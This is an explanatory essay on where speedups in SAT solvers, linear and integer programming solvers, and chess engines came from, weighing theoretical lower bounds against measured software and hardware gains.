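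Symmetry breaking is now used in competitions too. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, states that the winner of that year's main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for breaking symmetries. Haken's theorem holds for resolution but not for every method, much as the lower bound for sorting holds only for algorithms that compare items.

### Random formulas

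Random formulas are harder for solvers because they have no obvious pattern to exploit. Suppose each clause of a 3-SAT formula contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability 1/2. An assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so nearly all such formulas have no solution. Solvable formulas already become rare above about 4.27 clauses per variable, but the average stays high until 5.19 because a few formulas have a huge number of solutions.

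The hardest random formulas are close to this threshold. With far fewer clauses, solutions are easy to find, and with far more, contradictions appear sooner. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas above the threshold almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. In practice, solvers can refute random formulas near the threshold only up to several hundred variables, but they can handle some industrial formulas with millions.

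The theorem doesn't apply to formulas that have solutions, because those formulas have no refutations. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used ideas from physics to find solutions to random formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 clauses per variable. Their method is a heuristic and can't show that a formula has no solution.

### Time saved or larger formulas solved

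Progress on hard problems is commonly attributed to constant factors, heuristics and changes to the problem, but these only partly explain the progress on SAT. Faster propagation is a constant-factor gain, and much of the rest is heuristic. But solvers still solve the original problem exactly, and clause learning, counting and symmetry lowered the growth rate on particular families of formulas.

A faster solver can handle larger formulas, but how much larger depends on the family of formulas. A hundredfold speedup makes much larger formulas solvable when solving time is polynomial in their size. For pigeonhole formulas, if each extra pigeon triples the time, the same speedup adds only four pigeons.

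The most valuable gains have probably been in formulas that solvers previously couldn't handle. In competition data from 2007 to 2011, Grace found that the best times fell by 24 percent a year for formulas that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9 percent for those that had taken less than a second. She also reproduces older records by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, in which one formula took 30 minutes in 1994 and about a tenth of a second in 1996. Marques-Silva chose the examples to illustrate progress, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from hardware. Even so, his list includes one formula, c6288, that no solver he tried up to 2008 could solve.

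Extra computing power alone helps much less with the formulas that remain unsolved. In the 2026 competition, the parallel solver Mallob solved 300 formulas using 32 processor cores for up to 1,000 seconds per formula. With 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds, it had five times as much processor time and solved 301. Some of that time is wasted because many cores can't divide the work perfectly. The main-track winner solved 276 with a single core and a limit of 5,000 seconds, less than a sixth of the processor time available to the 32-core version.

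## Where did the speedups in linear and integer programming come from?

Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan when resources are limited and costs, benefits and resource use are all proportional to the amounts in the plan. Integer programming also requires some or all of those amounts to be whole numbers, which makes the problem NP-hard. Airlines, power companies and manufacturers rely on both. Since about 2001, integer programming software has improved more than linear programming software, even though linear programming has had a polynomial-time algorithm since 1979.

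### A workshop with two products

Suppose a workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of wood, and earns $50. A bookcase takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and earns $40. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. If it makes x desks and y bookcases, it wants to maximise 50x + 40y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a region with four corners: no production, 4 desks ($200), 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases ($210), and 3 bookcases ($120). Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so one of the corners is always a best plan. Here it is the $210 corner.

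If the workshop can sell only finished furniture, its problem becomes an integer program. Rounding the fractional plan down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase earns $190, but making 4 desks earns $200, so rounding misses the best plan. The workshop has only 13 possible whole-number plans, few enough to check by hand, but a problem with a hundred yes-or-no decisions can have up to about 10^30 possible plans.

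### The simplex method and its worst case

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner of the region and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. In the workshop example, it can go from making nothing to making 4 desks, and then to 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases. Both neighbours of that last corner earn less, and because the region has no dents, no plan further away can earn more. Bixby (2017) notes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* that the first problem solved this way had 77 variables and took 120 person-days by hand.

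Each move is a pivot, and a pivot rule chooses among the edges that improve the plan. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, in practice, the number of pivots grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs that force the simplex method to make exponentially many pivots.

One version has the constraint 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and, for each later variable, x_(j−1)/4 ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − x_(j−1)/4. The goal is to maximise the last variable. With two variables the region is a squashed square, with corners at (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). If the pivot rule always moves the lowest-numbered variable that gives an improvement, the simplex method visits the corners in that order, even though the first and last are neighbours.

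Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, and the rule still visits all of them. With 50 variables and 100 constraints, it makes about 10^15 pivots, which would take 36 years at a million per second, even though a single pivot in the right direction would reach the optimum. Researchers have since built similarly bad cases for almost every major pivot rule.

### Polynomial algorithms

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method surrounds the best plans with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), cuts it through the centre, keeps the half that contains them, and encloses that half in a new ellipsoid. With 1,000 variables, each step is guaranteed to shrink the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.05 percent.

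In practice the method was much slower than simplex. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) explains that the method's worst-case running time turned out to be typical. Researchers who replaced it with a version of simplex gave up the polynomial guarantee and got results that *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) calls "astonishing".

Narendra Karmarkar introduced the first practical polynomial method in 1984. Interior-point methods like Karmarkar's move through the middle of the region instead of along its edges. One way to do this in the workshop is to maximise

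50x + 40y + μ·[ln(24 − 6x − 4y) + ln(6 − x − 2y) + ln x + ln y].

Each logarithm drops towards minus infinity as the plan approaches a limit, which keeps the plan inside the region. As the solver gradually reduces μ towards zero, the plan moves towards the best corner. Each step requires solving a system of equations, but a few dozen steps are usually enough even for large problems. Bixby recalls that these methods "completely reset the bar" in the 1990s and that simplex unexpectedly kept pace. Commercial solvers now include both.

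### Why simplex is usually fast

Theorists first tried to explain why simplex is fast by averaging its running time over random linear programs. They proved polynomial bounds, but real linear programs have a lot of structure that random ones lack.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise in which an adversary chooses the worst linear program it can, and then small random noise changes every number in it. An algorithm does well under smoothed analysis if its expected running time is polynomial even for that worst choice. In the 50-variable Klee–Minty example, the first pivot improves the objective by only about 3 × 10^-30, so noise of one part in a million in every coefficient would overwhelm the pattern.

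Spielman and Teng's bound was polynomial but enormous. For d variables, n constraints and noise with standard deviation σ, it grew as σ^-30 · d^55 · n^86. Bach and Huiberts reduced this to

O(σ^(-1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4)) pivots.

If the hidden constants are 1, the old formula gives about 10^227 pivots for 10 variables, 20 constraints and noise of 0.01, and the new one gives about 38,000. A real problem of this size takes a few dozen pivots at most.

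A many-sided crystal casts a polygonal shadow, and their method moves along the shadow's outline from a corner that is best for a starting objective to one that is best for the real objective. The number of pivots depends on how many corners the shadow has. Bach and Huiberts choose the starting objective at random, so the adversary can't prepare a crystal whose shadow in that direction has too many corners.

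They also proved that no pivot rule can have a substantially better dependence on the noise than σ^(-1/2). With that dependence, reducing the noise a hundredfold multiplies the bound by 10, compared with 1,000 for the previous best bound. But the lower bound applies to linear programs with a huge number of constraints, about 10^26 for ten variables and noise of 0.01.

Smoothed analysis is the best-known explanation of why simplex is fast, but it fits real linear programs poorly. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that fewer than 0.1 percent of the coefficients in most practical problems are non-zero. Smoothed analysis adds noise to every coefficient, which makes all of them non-zero. If the noise is added only to the non-zero coefficients, simplex still takes exponentially many pivots on the Klee–Minty example.

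The theory also predicts that noisier data is easier to handle, but solver manuals tell users to enter data as precisely as possible. Small errors in the data can make a solution unusable. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1 percent to the coefficients of a constraint made the original solution violate it by 150 percent on average.

Bach and colleagues therefore started from the software, reading textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewing developers. Real solvers accept tiny violations of constraints and often shift the constraints' limits slightly at random. They proved that simplex with these features runs in expected polynomial time, under some assumptions about how users scale their data. This explanation is more convincing because its assumptions come from programs that people use, although a polynomial bound still allows faster growth than the roughly linear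 growth seen in practice.

### One model and a 43,000-fold gain

The best-known figure for software progress in linear programming is a 43,000-fold speedup between 1988 and 2003. Science advisers to the US president repeated it in 2010 as evidence that algorithms had outpaced hardware. It comes from Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz computer to solve one production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

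| Version | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The measurement is sound, but it describes a single very large model. The time to solve that model fell about 90-fold between 1997 and 2003. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, report that the average speedup between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3-fold across 677 models, though it was more than 20-fold for those with over 500,000 constraints. When a new method's running time grows more slowly with model size, choosing a larger model can increase the measured speedup. Hardly anyone in 1988 could have loaded the very large model used here, since even a 1999 test machine with 512 megabytes of memory could handle only slightly more variables than it contains.

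From a broader set of tests covering 1987 to 2001, Bixby concluded that linear programming software and computers had each become about 1,000 times faster. The software gain is about 43 times smaller than the famous figure. In his 2017 slides, Bixby reported "little progress since 2004". Practitioners considered the problem solved, although slow linear programs still held up about 2 percent of integer programs.

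### How integer programming solvers shrink the search

Most integer programming solvers use branch and bound. For the workshop, a solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves this relaxation, whose best plan earns $210. No whole-number plan can earn more. The workshop can't build half a bookcase, so the solver then considers two cases, at least 2 bookcases and at most 1.

With at least 2 bookcases, the best plan is 2 of each product, for $180. With at most 1, the relaxation gives 3⅓ desks and 1 bookcase, for about $207, so the solver splits this case again. The best profit is $190 with at most 3 desks and $200 with at least 4. This proves that $200 is the best possible profit, after the solver has solved five linear programs, called nodes. The number of nodes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

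A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Halving the labour constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the wood constraint to it gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y ≤ 4. With this cut, the relaxation gives 4 desks, so the solver needs one node instead of five.

Presolve simplifies a problem before the search, which can make the search exponentially smaller. Suppose 101 variables, each either 0 or 1, have to satisfy 2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₁₀₁ = 101. This is impossible because the left side is even and 101 is odd. But after branch and bound has fixed any 50 of the variables, fractional values for the rest can still satisfy the equation. Every branch therefore has at least 51 splits, and the tree has at least 2^51 ends, about 2 × 10^15. A presolver can avoid this search by dividing the equation by 2, because whole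 numbers can't add up to 50.5. Robert Jeroslow published examples of this kind in 1974. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 51 variables that made no progress in 32 million nodes, and attributes this to a similar pattern.

The choice of branching variable also affects the size of the tree. In strong branching, a solver tries several splits and chooses the one that most improves the bound. Solvers also use heuristics to search for good whole-number plans early. If the workshop's solver has found a $200 plan, it can discard any case whose relaxation can't exceed $200. The final proof that a plan is optimal is exact, apart from numerical tolerance, even if a heuristic found the plan.

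Many of these ideas were old when they became useful. Ralph Gomory published general cutting planes in 1958 and 1960, but commercial programs mostly relied on plain branch and bound until 1998, when CPLEX's developers implemented ideas from what Bixby calls a theoretical backlog. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2007 test that switched off one type of cut at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type, hurt performance most.

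Bixby's slides show the effect on a supply-chain model. CPLEX 5.0 took 489,870 nodes and 58 minutes in 1997, and CPLEX 11.0 took 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds in 2007. A faster computer may explain some of the difference in time but not the 40,000-fold drop in nodes.

### From 68-fold to 1.3 million-fold

Bixby estimated that integer programming software became 29,530 times faster between 1991 and 2007. A further 43-fold gain in Gurobi brought the total speedup to about 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. By this estimate, new software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a new computer.

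But Andrea Lodi compared the same 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX and found an average speedup of only 68-fold, according to Koch and colleagues. Bixby and Lodi used largely the same models, and their results differ mostly because they averaged differently. Lodi compared the two versions directly, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the models in that time. Lodi counted the rest as taking 30,000 seconds, which understates the gain, since some might have taken centuries. Bixby multiplied the speedups between successive versions, which can overstate the gain on any fixed set of models if each comparison gives more weight to models that have just become solvable.

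Bixby also had a commercial interest in the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that he designed and analysed the benchmark as Gurobi's chief executive, though it notes that the time limit made early solvers look better than they were. Competition among vendors has distorted other comparisons. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), a talk by Mittelmann updated in March 2026, recounts that Gurobi apologised at a 2018 conference after presenting results on 99 of a benchmark's 240 models as Mittelmann's own.

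### Twenty years of solvers

For each model, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest result from several solvers released around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020, so the comparison did not rely on any one company's solver. To isolate the effect of hardware, they also ran unchanged programs on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern 3.6 GHz processor.

| Source of speedup, 2001–2020 | Linear programs | Integer programs |
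|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20-fold | about 20-fold |
| Software | about 9-fold | about 50-fold |
| Both | about 180-fold | about 1,000-fold |

The software gains come to about 12 percent a year for linear programs and 22 percent a year for integer programs. Some of these gains depend on newer hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores while the old ones mostly used one.

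Speedups varied enormously between problems, which the averages don't show. New software and hardware together made one integer program 33 times faster to solve and another 43,725 times faster. For the second, the number of nodes fell from 28,354 to 1. The 43,725-fold speedup happens to be close to the famous figure for linear programming, and quoting it alone would be just as misleading.

The averages also leave out models that the old solvers couldn't finish within a day on the modern computer, including 149 of the 240 integer programs in the main 2017 benchmark set. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these 149 and solved 123 in under ten minutes. Koch and colleagues declined to summarize these results as a single speedup, which could have been anywhere from 37-fold to 8,125-fold depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved models.

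The choice of models probably favours the new solvers, because developers tune their programs on these benchmarks. The old solvers might also have done better with hand-chosen settings. But tuning is unlikely to account for most of the newly solvable models, given how much the search trees shrank on many of them.

### Why the NP-hard problem improved more

Linear programming software had less room to improve. The number of pivots already grew roughly in proportion to problem size, so developers worked mainly on making each step faster. They made better use of the zeros in the data, improved presolve and spread interior-point calculations over several cores. Koch and colleagues found that, given enough time and memory, the old software could solve all but a very few of the same linear programs. Most of the ninefold gain is therefore the kind of constant-factor improvement that sceptics describe.

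Integer programming solvers benefit from faster linear programming because they solve a linear program at every node of a search tree. They can also save time by searching fewer nodes, and a cut near the top of the tree may remove millions below it. The worst case remains exponential, but that doesn't determine how much today's software could still improve on an airline's schedule. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches".

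Extra computing power brought far fewer new problems within reach. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of 2 let them solve only 14 more integer programs. Software improvements may also be getting harder to find, since Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of models. Developers were still finding some in November 2025, when *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) described a new presolver, new cuts, two new heuristics and better handling of symmetry.

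### Graphics processors and lower accuracy

In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), which work best on dense tables of numbers. Newer linear programming methods suit GPUs better because these methods avoid solving large systems of equations. Such a method assigns a penalty to each constraint. It adjusts the plan to improve the objective after penalties, raises the penalty on any constraint that the plan violates, and repeats. The steps are mostly multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers, which a GPU can divide among thousands of small processors.

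Each of these steps takes little computation, but a solver may need many of them to reach high accuracy. Mittelmann tested GPU solvers on 21 quadratic programs, which extend linear programs by allowing squares and products in the objective. Tightening the error tolerance from 10^-4 to 10^-8 made Nvidia's cuOpt take about eight times as long on average and reduced the number it solved from 19 to 13. A rough answer may be fine for planning next year's production, but it is riskier for a model like the one in which a 0.1 percent change led to a 150 percent violation.

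GPUs gave only a small average speedup on 65 linear programs. The solver COPT averaged 25 seconds on an ordinary processor and 21 seconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, but it solved one fewer problem on the H100. GPUs look more useful for extremely large problems. On a newer chip, COPT solved a linear program with more than 200 million variables in about 12 minutes.

### The results of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a few weeks after AI systems had refuted ETH, OpenAI released solutions to the two main open problems about the complexity of linear programming.

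One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the limit on operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Khachiyan's algorithm is only weakly polynomial, because the number of operations it needs can also grow with the number of digits in the data. If the workshop recorded the profit on a desk as $50.000001 instead of $50, the limit would rise, even though the workshop still had two products and two resources. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two non-zero* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023) solved the special case in which each constraint involves no more than two variables, or each variable appears in no more than two constraints.

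The new algorithm settles a central question of theory, but it will probably do little for existing solvers. These solvers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so they seldom handle numbers of unlimited length. The polynomial that bounds the algorithm's running time could also be too large for the algorithm to be practical.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that in a d-dimensional region with n flat sides, a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners. For example, a cube has 3 dimensions and 6 sides, and 3 edges are enough. Francisco Santos's *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) gave the first exception, which has 43 dimensions and 86 sides. But the known exceptions exceeded Hirsch's limit by only a few percent, so a polynomial limit still seemed possible. Kalai, who led a public attempt to settle the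 question in 2010, welcomed the disproof as major progress in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

OpenAI's proof shows that in some regions even the shortest path between two corners has more edges than any polynomial allows. The textbook simplex method therefore can't run in polynomial time in the worst case, whatever pivot rule it uses. In the Klee–Minty example, by contrast, a better pivot rule could have reached the best corner in one step. Like Haken's theorem about pigeonhole formulas, OpenAI's result is a lower bound on one method, and other methods still solve linear programs in polynomial time.

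In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest region in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model Huiberts used. More importantly, real simplex programs shift the limits slightly and accept tiny violations, so they don't move strictly between exact corners. Bach and colleagues had already proved a polynomial bound with such shifts. Huiberts concludes that this trick, which programmers adopted because it worked, now "provably" speeds up the simplex method.

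## How did chess programs improve if chess cannot be searched fully?

An integer programming solver normally runs until it has proved that its plan is best, but a chess program has to move before its clock runs out, and outside simple endgames it rarely has a proof that its move is best. Theorists have also proved a stronger hardness result for chess than for integer programming, yet chess programs went from losing to amateurs in the 1960s to beating every human player.

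### What theorists proved about chess

The ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so a complexity bound needs a version of chess whose board can grow. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n × n board. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, explains that each side in their version has one king, while the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. By the time hierarchy theorem, the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

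*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof. The proof starts from a game in which two players take turns changing one of their own true/false variables, and certain combinations of values lose the game. A small group of chess pieces represents each variable, and White can force a win on the board exactly when the first player can force one in the variable game. The players can change the same variables repeatedly, so a game can be exponentially long. Real chess allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. With a similar rule on the n × n board, the problem needs only polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that it takes exponential time.

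None of this formally limits chess on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Ordinary chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, so a program could look up the best move in constant time from a table of them all, but the table would be far too large to build. Checkers on an n × n board is also EXPTIME-complete, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed by computation that the ordinary 8 × 8 game is a draw with best play. The number of positions in that game is roughly the square root of the number in chess. In chess, complete tables cover only endgames with up to seven pieces.

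The general result might still be informal evidence about the ordinary game. *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, argues that chess will always have a large core of tactics that resists simple analysis. Fraenkel warned in 2006 that a huge number of possible moves doesn't make a game hard. In nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. A moderate-sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but the winning strategy is easy. The player writes the pile sizes in binary and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1.

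Fraenkel asked whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. The endgame tables make this look unlikely. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and no human could find them. But a program can win without a perfect strategy, as in Go, because its opponents don't have one either.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Most chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, which might count the pieces on each side. The minimax method then works backwards from these scores, taking the highest wherever the program is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. With b possible moves at each turn and a depth of d turns, or plies, it evaluates b^d final positions. Chess averages about 35 possible moves per turn, so searching eight plies requires 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion,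 evaluations.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as an exhaustive search to the same depth while examining fewer positions. Suppose a program has found that a knight move leaves it one pawn ahead. It then considers a bishop move to which the opponent has 35 replies, and the first reply it examines wins the bishop. The program can skip the other 34, because the bishop move is already worse than the knight move.

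In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved a lower bound on this kind of search. For an even depth d, any algorithm must evaluate at least 2·b^(d/2) − 1 final positions to establish the correct score. To prove that the score is at least s, the algorithm needs only one good move at each of its own turns but must consider every reply, so only the opponent's turns multiply the number of positions, giving b^(d/2). To prove that the score is at most s, it must consider every move of its own but needs only one reply to each, which gives another b^(d/2). The bound subtracts 1 because the two sets share one position, at the end of the line where both sides play their chosen moves.

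For eight plies in chess, the bound is 3,001,249 evaluations, about 750,000 times fewer than minimax needs. The search still grows exponentially, because each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9. Grace cites a similar estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn, that a program must be six times as fast to search one ply deeper.

### How close programs came to the bound

Alpha-beta reaches the bound only if it always tries the best moves first. Programs get close by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, starting each round with the best moves from the last. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) cites measurements of four chess programs that searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many positions as the minimum. Perfect move ordering would therefore have made even the least efficient of them only 2.2 times faster, enough to search less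 than half a ply deeper.

But Knuth and Moore assumed a tree in which no position occurs twice. In chess, different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so a program can store its result and reuse it. Plaat and colleagues found that this cuts the minimum search about fourfold at nine plies. They also noticed that programs stop at the first reply that refutes a move, even when another would take less work to verify. For example, a refutation that uses a series of checks can take less work because it leaves the opponent few legal moves. The true minimum is too hard to compute, but they estimated that it is well below the usual figure, so programs that looked nearly optimal still had room to improve.

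### Skipping moves without proof

Engines saved much more by giving up the proof. Hsu (2012), in *α-β Pruning*, distinguishes exact methods, which skip a branch only after proving that it can't matter, from heuristic ones. Modern engines use both, and two of the main heuristics are:

- **Null-move pruning.** The engine tests what happens if it passes its turn. If a shallow search shows that it is still far ahead, it skips the full search. This can fail in positions where every legal move makes things worse, since passing would then be an advantage.
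- **Late move reductions.** The engine searches the moves low on its list less deeply, and returns to one only if the shallow search gives a surprisingly good score.

At 30 plies, the Knuth–Moore minimum is about 3 × 10^23 evaluations, which would take some 900 million years at 10 million per second. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, can report a depth of 30 within about a minute on a good desktop computer. At the same speed, it would search 600 million positions in a minute, so the count roughly doubles with each ply instead of growing 5.9-fold. This is more than a constant-factor gain because it lowers the search's growth rate.

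This improvement doesn't contradict the theorem, because Stockfish searches most lines to far fewer than 30 plies and has no proof that the moves it skips are worse. The lack of proof sometimes matters. For example, no engine plays the 549-move win correctly without the endgame tables.

### Neural evaluation

Better evaluation can also make up for a smaller search. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero convincingly beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero used a large neural network, trained on games it played against itself, to judge positions and choose which moves to explore.

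Stockfish's developers adopted a much smaller network in 2020. Its design, called NNUE, came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the first layer of the network instead of recalculating it. The engine examined fewer positions per second but scored about 63 percent against the version without the network. In 2023 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation.

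A program can even play well without any search. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games that Stockfish had analysed. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, roughly grandmaster level. Most of the computation took place during training instead of during the game, so a count of positions per second does not include it.

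### New engines on old computers, and the reverse

Researchers usually measure progress in chess on the Elo scale. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent. Grace found that programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware, though the estimates varied widely.

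In an earlier analysis, Levy and Newborn found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. That would mean faster hardware explained all of the progress in those years, which Grace considered implausible. On equal hardware, the engine Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list provided a rough test of old engines on a new computer. In 2008 the association switched to a machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 rating points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress in the list's top ratings from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress. But a much stronger version of Rybka joined the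 list at the same time as the new computer, so the jump reflects both better hardware and better software.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), forum user hippke tested Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, at the speeds of older computers. Under modern tournament conditions, the engine had a rating of about 3,400. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reports that it still reached about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 PC. It dropped to the level of world champion Garry Kasparov only on a 486 PC from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips that examined 200 million positions per second. By hippke's estimate, better software had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 100, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

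In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing test of new engines on old hardware and old engines on new hardware. If new engines need less computation, they should have an advantage on both. If developers have mostly learned to exploit bigger computers, new engines should lose much of their advantage on old hardware.

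hippke took up the second half in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, and found that existing ratings were little help. One large list had Stockfish 14 in first place at 3,745, on a processor that let it examine about 37 million positions per move. The same list included Fritz 5.32, from 1997, but its rating came from a Pentium 90. The gap between them therefore combines 24 years of progress in software and hardware, and hippke found no old engine on the list with a rating from a modern computer.

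### Why the split depends on the budget

Extra computing power helps a chess engine less when it already has a lot. In one set of matches that measured this, an engine played a copy of itself that examined half as many positions per move.

| Positions per move | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 Elo |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 Elo |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 Elo |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 Elo |

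Matches between copies of the same engine tend to exaggerate these gains, but the decline in gain per doubling affects any attempt to divide the credit between hardware and software. Suppose that over some period, hardware becomes 8 times faster, and new software needs only 1/64 as many positions to play equally well. Together these equal nine doublings of speed. If the old engine examined 8,000 positions per move, the same set of matches puts the combined gain at 1,337 points. The new software adds 1,050 points on the old computer, or 79 percent of the total, but only 713 on the new computer, or 53 percent. Both percentages are correct, and they differ only because the first counts the software improvement before the hardware and the second counts it after.

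In this example, the new software reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every budget. With real engines, the factor varies with the budget because developers tune them for current computers, as they do SAT solvers. hippke found that engines with neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do. A claim that software contributed half of the progress in chess therefore means little without the computing budget used for the comparison.

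### Computing power in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) looks for the effect of computing power in historical records from chess and four other fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | Errors about ⅓ °F smaller | 73–94% |
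| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In all five fields, steady gains required exponentially more computing power. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress could become too expensive if computers stop getting cheaper so quickly. There is less evidence for some fields than for others. The protein result comes from only five systems, and the researchers planned to study four oil companies but had good enough data for just one.

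For chess, they attribute the remaining 12 percent of the variation to other factors, such as algorithms. Software could have contributed more than 12 percent of the progress, because computers and chess programs improved over the same decades and the analysis credits computing power with any software progress that kept pace with it. The analysis also measures computing power in positions per second, which rises when programmers write faster code. hippke's experiment shows how much software progress this can hide, since Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov on a PC with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's power.

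Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in computing power with changes in performance, which removes the shared trend. In chess, the estimated gain from ten times the computing power fell to 93 points, computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation, and the result was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They note that this test is strict, because programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware. They base their causal claim mainly on experiments in each field, and such experiments show that faster computers make chess engines stronger. But the 88 percent is best read as the joint contribution of computers and the software that developers wrote to use them.

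### The search tree or the Elo scale?

The search tree alone could explain why chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. If each ply takes six times the computing power, a tenfold increase adds about 1.3 plies, or 257 points, which is close to the 242 in the historical data.

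But the Elo scale is also logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, counting a draw as half a win, so 242 points multiplies them by four. The odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.6, and each doubling of computing power multiplies them by about 1.5. Returns still diminish on this measure, but steady gains no longer look as if they require exponentially more computing power.

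The size of the tree doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. If only the tree's size mattered, ten times the computing power would probably help less in Go, but the historical gain is almost the same in both games. This could be a coincidence, since both figures include software progress and Go programs have relied on different search methods.

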